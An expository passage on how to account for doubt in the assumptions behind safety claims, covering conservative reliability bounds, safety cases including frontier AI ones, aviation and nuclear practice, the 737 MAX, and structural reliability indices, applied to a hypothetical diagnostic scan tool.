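*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies this formula to catastrophes that experts consider extremely unlikely. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is conditional on the report's argument being sound. If the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the probability of catastrophe given a flaw is one in 1,000, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

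Retractions of biomedical papers give a rough idea of how often arguments are flawed. One statistical model estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. This is indirect evidence about risk reports, since a retracted paper may have nothing to do with probabilities and many flawed papers are never retracted.

An argument can fail because of an error in its theory, its model of the situation, or its calculations, and Ord and colleagues recommend estimating the chance of each separately. For the scan tool, the theory is the rank argument, which mathematicians have checked many times. The calculation is the code that picks the 900th smallest score. The model is the claim that the clinic's cases are exchangeable with the hospital's, and most of the doubt should be about this claim.

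Their test case was the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One possible cause was strange matter, a hypothetical form that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. A 1999 analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. The argument relied on the survival of stars despite natural particle collisions and had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the estimated risk.

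The safety argument did have a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth's long survival, which is weaker evidence than it seems because nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected this in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Their new bound on the risk was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the old one. The episode is good evidence that expert safety arguments contain undetected flaws, but it gives no reason to think that a flaw makes disaster likely.

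Whether the risk from the Large Hadron Collider is acceptable depends on that second probability. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the probability of disaster must then be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues call these numbers illustrative and admit that nobody has much idea how likely disaster would be given a flaw. They conclude that the safety report should not be the final word. Someone confident that disaster is very unlikely even if the argument is flawed could accept their formula but reject that conclusion.

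A clinic is better placed than the physicists, because people have measured what happens when the assumptions behind coverage fail. The 36% figure comes from tests on small language models, so it may be wrong for a scan tool, but a vendor could run similar tests on its own product.

### Confidence in reliability claims

Engineers who assess safety software reached the same formula from another direction. They measure reliability by the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a system fails when something calls on it to act. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, considered an expert who will say only that this probability is below y with confidence 1 − x. The worst belief consistent with that statement puts probability 1 − x on a failure rate of exactly y and probability x on certain failure. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

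(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy.

If y is the stated miss rate and x is the doubt about the assumptions, this is the bound with f = 1. In their version, x covers every reason the failure rate might exceed y, including limited test data as well as false assumptions.

Bloomfield and colleagues used the bound to examine a habit they had seen in real safety cases. An engineer who needs to show a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 gathers evidence for 1 in 10,000, then treats the 1 in 1,000 claim as certain. The bound supports this only if the engineer is at least 99.91% confident in the 1 in 10,000 claim. For a requirement of 1 in 100,000, the confidence must exceed 99.999%, and the researchers doubt that anyone would believe an expert who claimed to be that confident. For similar reasons, regulators in some industries limit how small a probability an applicant may claim.

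Conservative Bayesian inference extends this reasoning to test results. The assessor states only the beliefs she is willing to defend. The method takes every full prior distribution consistent with those beliefs, updates each on the evidence using Bayes' theorem, and gives the most pessimistic result. As she states more beliefs, the result approaches that of an ordinary Bayesian analysis, according to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025).

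Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, worked out the case of a system that passes n tests without failing. The worst prior still has two points, y and some higher failure rate z, and the bound is the largest value over z of

[y(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + z(1 − z)ⁿx] / [(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + (1 − z)ⁿx].

The table shows their results for an expert who claims a failure probability below 0.05%.

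| Tests passed without failure | Bound if the expert is 90% confident | Bound if 99% confident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 1.05% |
| 10 | 0.42% | 0.085% |
| 50 | 0.13% | 0.057% |
| 500 | 0.058% | 0.051% |

The bound falls quickly because a single success rules out a system that always fails. The worst remaining possibility is a system that fails rarely enough to have passed the tests, and each further success lowers that failure rate. For the tool with a stated miss rate of 1 in 1,000 and a 2% doubt, the same formula gives a bound of 0.115% after 50 correct lists in a row, compared with 2.1% before them.

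No number of successes can bring the bound below y unless the expert says more about how likely the lower rates are. As with the audits described earlier, the tests must also represent real use, and someone must recognize every failure.

The calculation's assumption that the tests are independent is also open to doubt. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) uses conservative Bayesian inference to account for this doubt, and warns that ignoring even very slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

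Bishop and colleagues add that a bound for one demand is the wrong input for questions about many demands. In the 2.1% example, there is a 98% chance that the assumptions hold. If they do, and misses are independent, the chance that the lists for 100 patients are all correct is about 90%, so the overall chance is at least 89%. Treating 2.1% as an independent chance of a miss for each patient would give only 12%.

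### Objections to the calculation

No data set supplies the assumption doubt, so a critic can object that the formula only makes a guess look rigorous. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers a similar complaint about estimates of AI risk by pointing to the space shuttle *Challenger*, where the engineers who warned against the launch had no large statistical trials either. Whenever doing nothing is one of the options, people have to work with rough expert probabilities. A clinic that leaves the doubt out of its calculation is in effect guessing that it is zero, which is usually a worse guess than a rough estimate.

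The clinic can also calculate how much doubt it could tolerate, which avoids having to name a precise number. Suppose it would accept a miss rate of up to 15% from a tool calibrated at 10%. If f is 36%, the doubt can be as high as 5/26, or 19%. If f is 100%, it can be as high as 5/90, or 5.6%. Someone who has compared the two sites can reasonably judge whether the doubt is above or below these figures.

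This is much harder for strict claims. If the stated rate is 0.1% and the clinic can accept 0.5%, the doubt in the worst case must be below 0.4%. Bishop and colleagues point out that experts are poor at estimating probabilities that small, so the objection is strong here. It applies to the vendor's claim as much as to the formula, because a strict miss rate is useful only to someone who can justify that little doubt.

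Another complaint is that setting f to 1 is too harsh. Bishop and colleagues agree that the bound is too conservative to be practical when it rests on prior beliefs alone. An experiment by Bloomfield and colleagues gives some idea of how conservative it is. They asked 12 experts to judge the failure probability of a safety system from the nuclear industry. Nine were about 90% confident that it was below 1%, and their fuller answers implied an average failure probability of about 1%. The worst-case bound for someone 90% confident that the probability is below 1% is 10.9%. But the other three experts judged the system's failure rate to be very high, and the worst case is meant to allow for the possibility that such experts are right.

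A clinic can use a lower f if it has evidence for one. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of an expert who is sure they are not wrong by more than a factor of 100. For a stated rate of 0.1%, f is then 10%, and with a 2% doubt the bound falls from 2.1% to 0.3%. They warn that such a limit is harder to defend than the worst case. A miss rate measured in several deliberately mismatched deployments would be a better basis for f, as long as the clinic's own mismatch is unlikely to be more severe.

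The most important objection for coverage is that assumptions can fail to different degrees. No two hospitals have exactly the same patients, so strict exchangeability is almost certainly false, and the formula is useless when the doubt is nearly 100%. Ord and colleagues avoid this problem by asking whether a theory or model is adequate, meaning accurate enough for the purpose, rather than correct. For the scan tool, one could call the assumption adequate if the total variation distance between the two populations is at most 0.01. The miss rate is then at most 11% when the assumption is adequate, and d is the probability that the distance exceeds 0.01.

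A strict target needs a tighter limit on the distance. To keep a stated miss rate of 0.1% from rising above 0.2%, the distance must be at most 0.001, and a clinic will have far more doubt that the distance is that small. A strict claim also leaves less room for such doubt.

One can also divide the possibilities more finely. If there is an 80% chance of a negligible shift with a 10% miss rate, a 15% chance of a moderate shift with a 15% miss rate, and a 5% chance of a severe shift with a 36% miss rate, the overall probability of a miss is 0.08 + 0.0225 + 0.018, or about 12%.

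A small audit also gives more reassurance when failed assumptions would raise the miss rate a lot. Suppose the clinic starts with a 5% probability that the assumptions fail, then finds two misses among 20 randomly chosen patients. If failure would mean a 36% miss rate, that probability falls to about 0.15%. If failure would mean a 15% miss rate, it falls only to about 4%, because two misses in 20 are almost as likely at 15% as at the 10% rate expected when the assumptions hold.

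### Writing the assumptions into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers often draw it as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) defines in its *GSN Community Standard* (2021). In the diagram, a goal is a claim to be supported, a strategy explains how smaller goals support a larger one, and a solution points to evidence.

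Two further elements record what the argument takes for granted. A context element describes the circumstances in which a claim applies, such as the patients and the software version. An assumption element is a claim that the author states without support. When SCSC translates the notation into a more general data format for safety arguments, an assumption becomes an ordinary claim labeled "assumed", so a reviewer can easily list every such claim and ask for evidence.

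Reviewers can also attach a defeater, a specific reason why part of the argument might be wrong. A defeater can challenge any element, including an assumption, according to the guide to the notation's terms from fortiss, a German research institute. Defeaters are central to Assurance 2.0, a method of building and judging such arguments. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) assess confidence by checking the logic, estimating probabilities, inviting challenges and examining the remaining risks. If nobody confirms or refutes a defeater, the claim it challenges counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, including the main claim at the top of the argument.

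UL 4600, an American safety standard for automated vehicles, connects the safety argument to what happens on the road. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* explains that the standard requires a structured safety argument but does not prescribe particular sensors or designs. The standard's safety performance indicators each compare a measurement with a threshold, and the result is either true or false. According to *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), every indicator belongs to a claim in the safety case, which it supports if true and falsifies if false.

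A small argument for the scan tool might use all of these elements.

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Top goal | A new patient's list has at most a 15% chance of omitting the correct diagnosis |
| Context | Adults referred to this clinic in 2026, one named version of the model, 16-bit precision, temperature 1 |
| Strategy | Combine the calibrated miss rate with the assumption doubt |
| Goal 1 | If the clinic's cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases, the chance of a miss is at most 10% |
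| Solution for goal 1 | The proof and the records of the 999 calibration cases |
| Goal 2 | The doubt about exchangeability is at most 5% |
| Solution for goal 2 | A comparison of patients, labels and settings at the two sites |
| Assumption | Every confirmed diagnosis is the true one |
| Defeater of goal 2 | The clinic's computer may run the model at lower precision |
| Indicator for goal 2 | An audit of 200 random patients finds at most 27 misses |

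The top goal follows from the two smaller ones even if every list misses when exchangeability fails, because 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.05 is 14.5%. The margin is thin, so if 1% of the confirmed diagnoses are wrong, the bound rises to just over 15% and the argument no longer supports its goal. A reviewer can see this because the argument states the assumption on its own line.

The defeater leaves goal 2 and the top goal unsupported until somebody checks the computer's settings, however good the calibration was. The check might take five minutes, but a coverage figure alone would give nobody a reason to do it.

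The indicator needs a more careful reading than the rule for UL 4600 suggests, because a tool with a 10% miss rate still fails this audit 4.3% of the time. But if a failure of exchangeability would mean a 36% miss rate, the tool would then be nearly certain to fail the audit. A failed audit would therefore raise the doubt about exchangeability from 5% to about 55%, and Goal 2 would lose its support. The stricter UL 4600 rule suits indicators without random variation, such as whether the installed software is the version named in the context.

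### Confidence figures for frontier AI

Developers of the most capable AI models have begun to adopt safety cases. In its initial guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) finds that existing proposals for AI alignment safety cases depart from many of the methods that other industries developed.

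*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to put numbers on such an argument. It uses a published template arguing that an AI system lacks the ability to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. One part of the template claims that the developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. That claim depends on three steps, which are detecting the attack within one day, revising the safety case within five and shutting the system down within one. Four supporting claims justify the evidence and the breakdown into steps, bringing the total to seven components.

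Assurance 2.0 offers two ways to combine the seven probabilities. The product method multiplies them, which is correct if the components are independent. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the seven doubts and subtracts the total from 1. This is the union bound from the earlier discussion of many decisions in a row, so it holds even if the components are dependent, although Barrett and colleagues write that both methods require independence.

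For illustration, they gave the three main claims probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. With their values for the supporting claims, the product method gave a confidence of about 0.2 and the sum of doubts gave zero. Under either method, an overall confidence of 95% would require a probability of about 99.3% for each of the seven components. They consider this extremely difficult, and the seven components make up only one fragment of a much larger argument.

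These inputs are invented, so the results don't estimate the safety of any real system. The same arithmetic applies to any argument in which every part must be true, including the one about the scan tool. If the clinic has a 1% doubt about each of the six items in the earlier comparison of calibration and deployment, its total doubt could be as high as 6%.

Barrett and colleagues propose obtaining better inputs through a version of the Delphi method, in which experts estimate a probability and revise it after seeing one another's reasons. In their version, language models replace the experts. Barrett and colleagues value the procedure because it is reproducible, but a reproducible estimate can still be wrong, and models trained on similar data may share the same mistakes. The researchers leave open whether anyone can reach the confidence that catastrophic risks would require.

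They suggest that separate arguments for the same claim might help, as in the physicists' safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider. The physicists argued that any black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't evaporate couldn't lose their electric charge as a dangerous one would have to, and that the survival of dense stars rules out the remaining dangerous cases. If two arguments each have a 10% chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1%. If both depend on the same team's measurements, and those have a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are flawed is at least 5%.

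## How aviation, nuclear power, structural engineering and medicine treat claims that rest on assumptions

Safety cases are new to AI developers, but aircraft makers, reactor operators, structural engineers and medical device makers have long had to defend safety claims whose assumptions nobody can fully verify.

| Field | Typical claim | What it assumes | Who checks | If the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
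| Aviation | A catastrophic failure is rarer than about once in a billion flight hours | Parts fail independently and crews respond as expected | The manufacturer, then the regulator | Accident investigation and redesign |
| Nuclear power | Damage to the reactor core is rarer than a set frequency | The model includes every important way an accident can develop | The operator, outside reviewers and the regulator | Backup systems have to prevent the accident |
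| Structural engineering | A building has a reliability index of at least 3.8 over 50 years | Nobody makes a serious mistake in design or construction | Independent checkers and site inspectors | Spare strength may prevent a collapse |
| Medicine | A device has a measured accuracy for a stated use | Patients and use resemble those in the validation study | The manufacturer, then the regulator | Correction, recall or a narrower use |

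### Aviation's one-in-a-billion target

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration for makers of large aircraft, sets limits on the probability of system failures. The manufacturer lists the ways its systems can fail and classifies each by its effects. A failure condition is catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, and its average probability must be on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. The limit is 10⁻⁷ for hazardous conditions and 10⁻⁵ for major ones, which significantly reduce safety margins or add to the crew's workload.

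Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting the target would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. This implies about 100 million flight hours in total, or nine hours a day for each aircraft. They consider the target reasonable because each aircraft has many systems that could cause a disaster.

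The 10⁻⁹ figure comes from rough estimates. In the 1960s, British regulators certifying Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore allowed all systems together one in 10 million flight hours. Analysing every hazard jointly was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁷/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. If an aircraft had 300 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, their combined rate would be three times the original allowance.

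The FAA has kept these values because aircraft designed with them and the accompanying qualitative rules have been acceptably safe in service. It does not present the values as goals for the accident rate. Their safety record is good evidence for the whole method, but it doesn't show that any particular calculation of 10⁻⁹ is accurate.

Those qualitative rules limit how a manufacturer can use a low calculated failure rate. It must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however reliable the part is, and must design the aircraft so that no such failure is catastrophic. It therefore cannot use a calculated failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰ to justify leaving out a backup. The FAA makes an exception for failures that any experienced person would agree could not realistically happen, but manufacturers may not use probabilities to argue for it. A calculated rate that meets the 10⁻⁹ limit is also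 not enough if experience shows that the failure can occur.

The FAA also restricts averaging. Suppose a failure matters only during landing and has a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight. Averaged over a ten-hour flight, that is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which meets the target. The FAA instead has manufacturers divide the probability per flight by one hour, which gives 5 × 10⁻⁹, five times the target. It ordinarily allows at most a factor of three for imprecision. For similar reasons, it usually has manufacturers assign a probability of 1 to any condition the aircraft is designed to meet, such as flight in cloud. A manufacturer therefore can't offset poor performance in cloud with good performance in clear weather, whereas easy scans can offset hard ones in a marginal coverage figure.

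Manufacturers must identify and justify the assumptions behind every analysis. They can use experience with similar systems, allowing for differences in design, use and environment. If they cannot validate an important assumption, they must add margin to the analysis or design, or show that the conclusion would hold even if the assumption were somewhat wrong. They can later use service data to reduce this margin, for example by inspecting a part less often.

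### Why testing cannot show such low rates

Engineers estimate the failure rates of physical parts from records of how often those parts wear out or break. Software, which doesn't wear out, fails when an input triggers a mistake that was there from the start, so its failure rate depends on how often such inputs arrive.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing would take to measure a very low failure rate. Their example was a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure in a ten-hour flight, ten times stricter than the FAA's target. Its average time to failure is 10/10⁻⁹, or 10¹⁰ hours.

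| Copies tested at the same time | Expected time until one fails |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure gives a very uncertain estimate of the failure rate, and testing without failures takes too long. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour takes three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying nine hours a day, would need about 900 years.

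Developers can also extrapolate from the bugs they find, but reaching the required reliability can still take far too long. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, the chance that a program failed on an input fell from 98% after programmers removed the first bug to 0.08% after they removed the sixth. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs per second would need a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that level, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at normal operating speed.

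Reliability tends to improve more slowly as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini give data from the testing of a command and control system, whose estimated average time to the next failure rose by a factor of 3.6 between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time rose by a factor of almost 12. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so those that remain are harder to find and removing each one helps less.

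They also warn that test results predict reliability in use only if the test inputs are statistically representative of the inputs in use. Coverage guarantees depend on exchangeability in much the same way. They note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to convert a result from one environment into a result for another.

Systems that run rarely and that engineers can test quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. A scan tool can process old scans much faster than patients arrive, but someone also has to know whether each answer is right, and no computer can speed up a biopsy. In their 2011 follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini argue that cheaper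 computing has made enormous numbers of simulated tests feasible, but that confidence is limited by doubt about whether the simulator is faithful and whether the program that marks the answers is correct.

### Multiplying failure rates that are not independent

Engineers can reach very low failure rates for hardware by combining parts that fail independently. Some have tried to do the same for software by having separate teams write three versions of a program, which then vote on each output. The system fails only if at least two versions are wrong on the same input. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, the chance that the system fails on a given input is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or 3 × 10⁻¹². At one input per second, this is about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour.

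Butler and Finelli show that if failures are not assumed to be independent, the failure probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1% per hour. Assuming independence can therefore change the result by a factor of a million. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs each. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, probably because people tend to make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem.

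Tests of feasible length can reveal strong dependence between versions, but they can't establish the degree of independence that the calculation of the system's failure rate needs. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing then has about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. If the engineers concluded from such a result that the versions were independent, they would calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is more than 300 times too low.

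### Checking how software was made

Since nobody can measure such a low failure rate, the FAA instead accepts development assurance as evidence for complex software. Developers follow planned steps to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and code, with stricter steps for software whose failure would have worse effects. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one standard leaves out methods that predict software reliability from development data because its writers lacked confidence in the results.

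Littlewood and Strigini object that regulators set a numerical requirement and then, because nobody can demonstrate that it has been met, accept other evidence that doesn't demonstrate it either. Good practice probably reduces the number of faults, but they found little data on how much, and no agreement about what reliability to infer from compliance with the leading standard for industrial safety software. Some engineers defend assurance without probabilities because the probabilities can't be established. Littlewood and Strigini reply that people need probabilities even to argue about which practices make accidents less likely.

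Evidence of a careful development process may support the claim that software contains no faults at all. It might justify 99% confidence that a small program is perfect, without showing that the program's failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ if it isn't. A conformal guarantee, by contrast, gives a failure rate that is high enough to check by testing, usually around 10% rather than one in a billion. Process evidence is still relevant to coverage because it can show, for example, that the developers kept the calibration cases separate from training.

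### The Boeing 737 MAX

An assumption about people can matter as much as one about equipment. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board examined how Boeing had assessed MCAS, a flight-control function involved in both crashes.

Boeing had fitted an older design with larger engines, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. MCAS countered this by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down. It operated in manual flight with the flaps retracted if either of two sensors showed the nose pointing too high relative to the airflow. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS acted again after five seconds if the sensor reading stayed high.

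Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS operated when it should not, and classified this as a major hazard, two levels below catastrophic. The classification depended on pilots responding quickly and correctly. Boeing assumed that

- pilots would readily recognize the problem and could counter it with normal use of the controls;
- this would not require exceptional skill or strength;
- they would immediately adjust the stabilizer to relieve the force on the controls;
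- they would follow the procedure they had memorized for a runaway stabilizer, which includes cutting off its electric motor.

These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models. Boeing also tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would, but it did not simulate a faulty sensor causing the movement. A faulty sensor that triggers MCAS also makes the control column shake to warn of a stall, and it produces alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagree. Pilots in the simulator experienced none of these warnings.

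On October 29, 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The flight-control software MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew fully countered all but the last few movements, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They noticed the repeated movements, switched off the stabilizer trim motor and landed safely.

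On March 10, 2019, the sensor readings on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 differed by 59 degrees. The crew discussed the cut-off switches, and flight data suggest that they used them. But the stabilizer was already holding the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the controls. The data also suggest that the motor was on again shortly before the crash, and MCAS moved the stabilizer once more.

The pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed on any of the three flights. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts might affect pilots' responses. Its findings relied on preliminary accident reports, and it acknowledged that training, design and experience also affect what pilots do. Boeing's classification depended on crews reliably recovering promptly. The two crashes are strong evidence that crews could not be relied on to do so, although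 the safe landing shows that recovery was possible.

Classifying the hazard as major also exempted it from the FAA's rule that no single failure may be catastrophic, so the design could allow one faulty sensor to trigger MCAS. The mistaken assumption about pilots thus removed a reason to protect against sensor failure.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to have Boeing and other manufacturers reassess designs that relied on pilots responding immediately, taking into account all the alerts pilots might face, and to tell foreign regulators about the problem. It also asked for validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and for cockpit systems that show which action is most urgent.

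Under the FAA's 2024 guidance, manufacturers verify that warnings appear in every relevant situation, that crews will recognize them and that crews can reasonably be expected to act in time. Manufacturers should also consider what happens if the crew does nothing or acts wrongly. The FAA still does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of a crew error. If the warnings are recognizable and the workload isn't excessive, the analysis can assume that the crew's action succeeds. These checks are much better than an untested assumption, but the calculation still implicitly assumes a probability of success very close to 1.

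Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that intensive and expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities are often wrong, and that this need not involve bad faith. A hospital could repeat Boeing's error by testing whether doctors notice a wrong list on an otherwise normal scan. If a faulty scanner causes the wrong lists, the images doctors rely on to catch the mistakes will also be poor.

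### Generalization bounds for machine learning in aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has begun to adapt aviation's methods to machine learning. It asks applicants for quantifiable generalization bounds in the second issue of its concept paper on the subject, from 2024. A generalization bound is an upper limit on how much worse a model's average error may be on new cases than on the cases used to measure it. The bound holds with a stated probability, such as 95%, and usually requires that cases be drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

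For a finished model tested on n separate cases, the simplest bound is

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where δ is the probability that the bound fails. With 10,000 test images and δ = 5%, the last term is 1.2 percentage points. If the model made no errors at all, the rule of three would give a tighter limit of 0.03%, which is still far from one in a billion. Bounds that use the training data instead of separate test cases are often much looser for large neural networks.

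Like a coverage guarantee, the bound does not apply to cases from a different distribution. To address this, EASA separately requires applicants to define the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work, and to show that their data represent it. For a camera that recognizes runways, the domain might specify the weather, the time of day and the angle of approach. EASA also expects monitoring of whether the system is operating within its domain.

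Under this arrangement, an applicant must support the distribution assumption with evidence. However, checking that each input is within the permitted range does not show that inputs occur in the same proportions as in the test data. If 5% of the test images show fog but 40% of the landings on a particular route are in fog, every landing may be within the permitted range while the average error is much higher than the bound.

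### Key assumptions in nuclear risk assessments

Operators of nuclear power plants use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the frequency of severe accidents. They model the events that could start an accident, the systems and people that could stop it, and the probability that each system or person fails. The result is an estimated annual frequency of damage to the reactor core.

NUREG-1855, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) revised in 2017, explains how to handle uncertainty in risk assessments. It separates uncertainty about the numbers, such as how often a pump fails, from uncertainty about the model and about whether the model leaves something out. An assumption is key if a reasonable alternative could change the decision. The analyst replaces the assumption with the alternative, recalculates the risk and compares the result with the limit used for the decision.

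Suppose an operator wants to test a backup pump less often and calculates that this would add 6 × 10⁻⁷ to the yearly frequency of core damage. The NRC treats an increase below 10⁻⁶ as very small. The calculation assumes that staff fail to start the pump in time in 1% of emergencies. If the increase is proportional to that failure rate, a rate of 2% would raise it to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, which is above the limit, so the assumption about staff is key to this decision. An assumption about valve repairs is not key if changing it raises the increase only to 6.5 × 10⁻⁷.

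When a key assumption is hard to defend, the operator can gather evidence, change the proposal, add a safeguard or monitor the plant for signs that the assumption is false. The NRC also considers whether enough independent layers of protection and safety margin remain, so a favourable calculation alone isn't sufficient.

This method suits coverage because it ties each assumption to a decision. Suppose a clinic can accept a miss rate of 15% from the scan tool. In the earlier example where the 999 calibration scans came from 37 patients, the average miss rate rose only to 10.5%. That is within the clinic's limit, so independence between scans is not a key assumption for the average. The mix of patients is key, because raising the share of hard scans from 20% to 60% brought the miss rate to 20%. But the test covers only the alternatives that someone thinks of, and the MCAS case shows that an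 analyst can examine a failure carefully and still leave out the other effects that accompany it.

### Limits on claims for one computer-based system

British nuclear regulators have generally treated a failure probability of about one in 10,000 demands as the lowest that an operator can credibly claim for a single computer-based protection system. A demand is an occasion when something goes wrong and the system has to shut the reactor down.

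The plant's protection as a whole may need to be much more reliable than a single computer-based system. Littlewood and Strigini report a required failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand for protection at Sizewell B, a reactor in eastern England, and 10⁻⁹ for a later design, the UK EPR. If a computer-based system can be credited with only 10⁻⁴, reaching 10⁻⁷ requires a second system that fails at most once in every 1,000 times the first fails. Sizewell B has a second protection system that does not depend on software. During the British assessment of the UK EPR, regulators questioned the reliability claimed for its computers, and the designers lowered those claims and added a backup without computers.

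In the earlier formula for assumption doubt, a limit of 10⁻⁴ in effect sets a minimum of one in 10,000 for the doubt about the operator's argument. Under this limit, engineers gain nothing from a more optimistic calculation and have to add a different kind of protection.

Any fixed limit is crude. Littlewood and Strigini say that they never proposed the universal limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ that some readers attribute to them, and that they would consider such a limit absurd. The evidence can support much stronger claims about a nuclear protection system, which may be a few lines of code, than about a vast, distributed air traffic control system. Their objection is statistically sound, but a regulator may still prefer a limit that is sometimes too strict to a case-by-case judgment that a determined applicant can influence.

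### A reliability index that does not predict collapses

Structural engineers in Europe design to a number that their own standard does not treat as a real failure rate. EN 1990, the basis of the European design codes, uses a reliability index β, which corresponds to a calculated failure probability through

P(failure) = Φ(−β),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. In the 2002 edition, the target for ordinary buildings is 3.8 over 50 years, or about one failure in 14,000 buildings. For buildings whose collapse would have especially serious consequences, such as grandstands, it is 4.3, or about one in 120,000.

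EN 1990 describes the calculated probability of structural failure as notional and says it need not match the actual frequency of failure, which depends mainly on human error. The calculation allows for unusually strong winds and unusually weak steel, but not for mistakes such as a misplaced decimal point in the design or bolts left out during construction.

Designers of ordinary buildings rarely calculate the index. They multiply the expected loads by safety factors, divide the strength of the materials by others, and check that the structure still holds. The committees that write the codes use the index to choose these factors so that a steel beam and a concrete one have similar safety margins.

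A reliability index can be useful for comparing designs even when it predicts their failure rates wrongly. In an invented example, design A has an index of 3.8 and design B has 3.3, so their calculated failure probabilities are about 0.007% and 0.048%. If human error causes another 0.05% of buildings of each design to fail, the actual rates are about 0.057% and 0.098%. The index ranks the designs correctly, but A's actual failure rate is about eight times the calculated one, and the relative difference between the designs is smaller than the index implies.

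Structural design codes deal with human error separately from the calculation, which can leave it out because other people are responsible for controlling it. The codes assume that qualified people design and build the structure, and they recommend stricter checking and inspection, including checks by an outside organization, where a collapse would be worse. They also call for structures that can lose a part without collapsing entirely.

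Buyers can't use a coverage target to rank tools the way engineers use the reliability index to rank designs, because good and bad models meet the target equally well. Buyers would have to compare the lengths of the tools' lists, using the same target and the same cases.

### Intended use and planned changes in medicine

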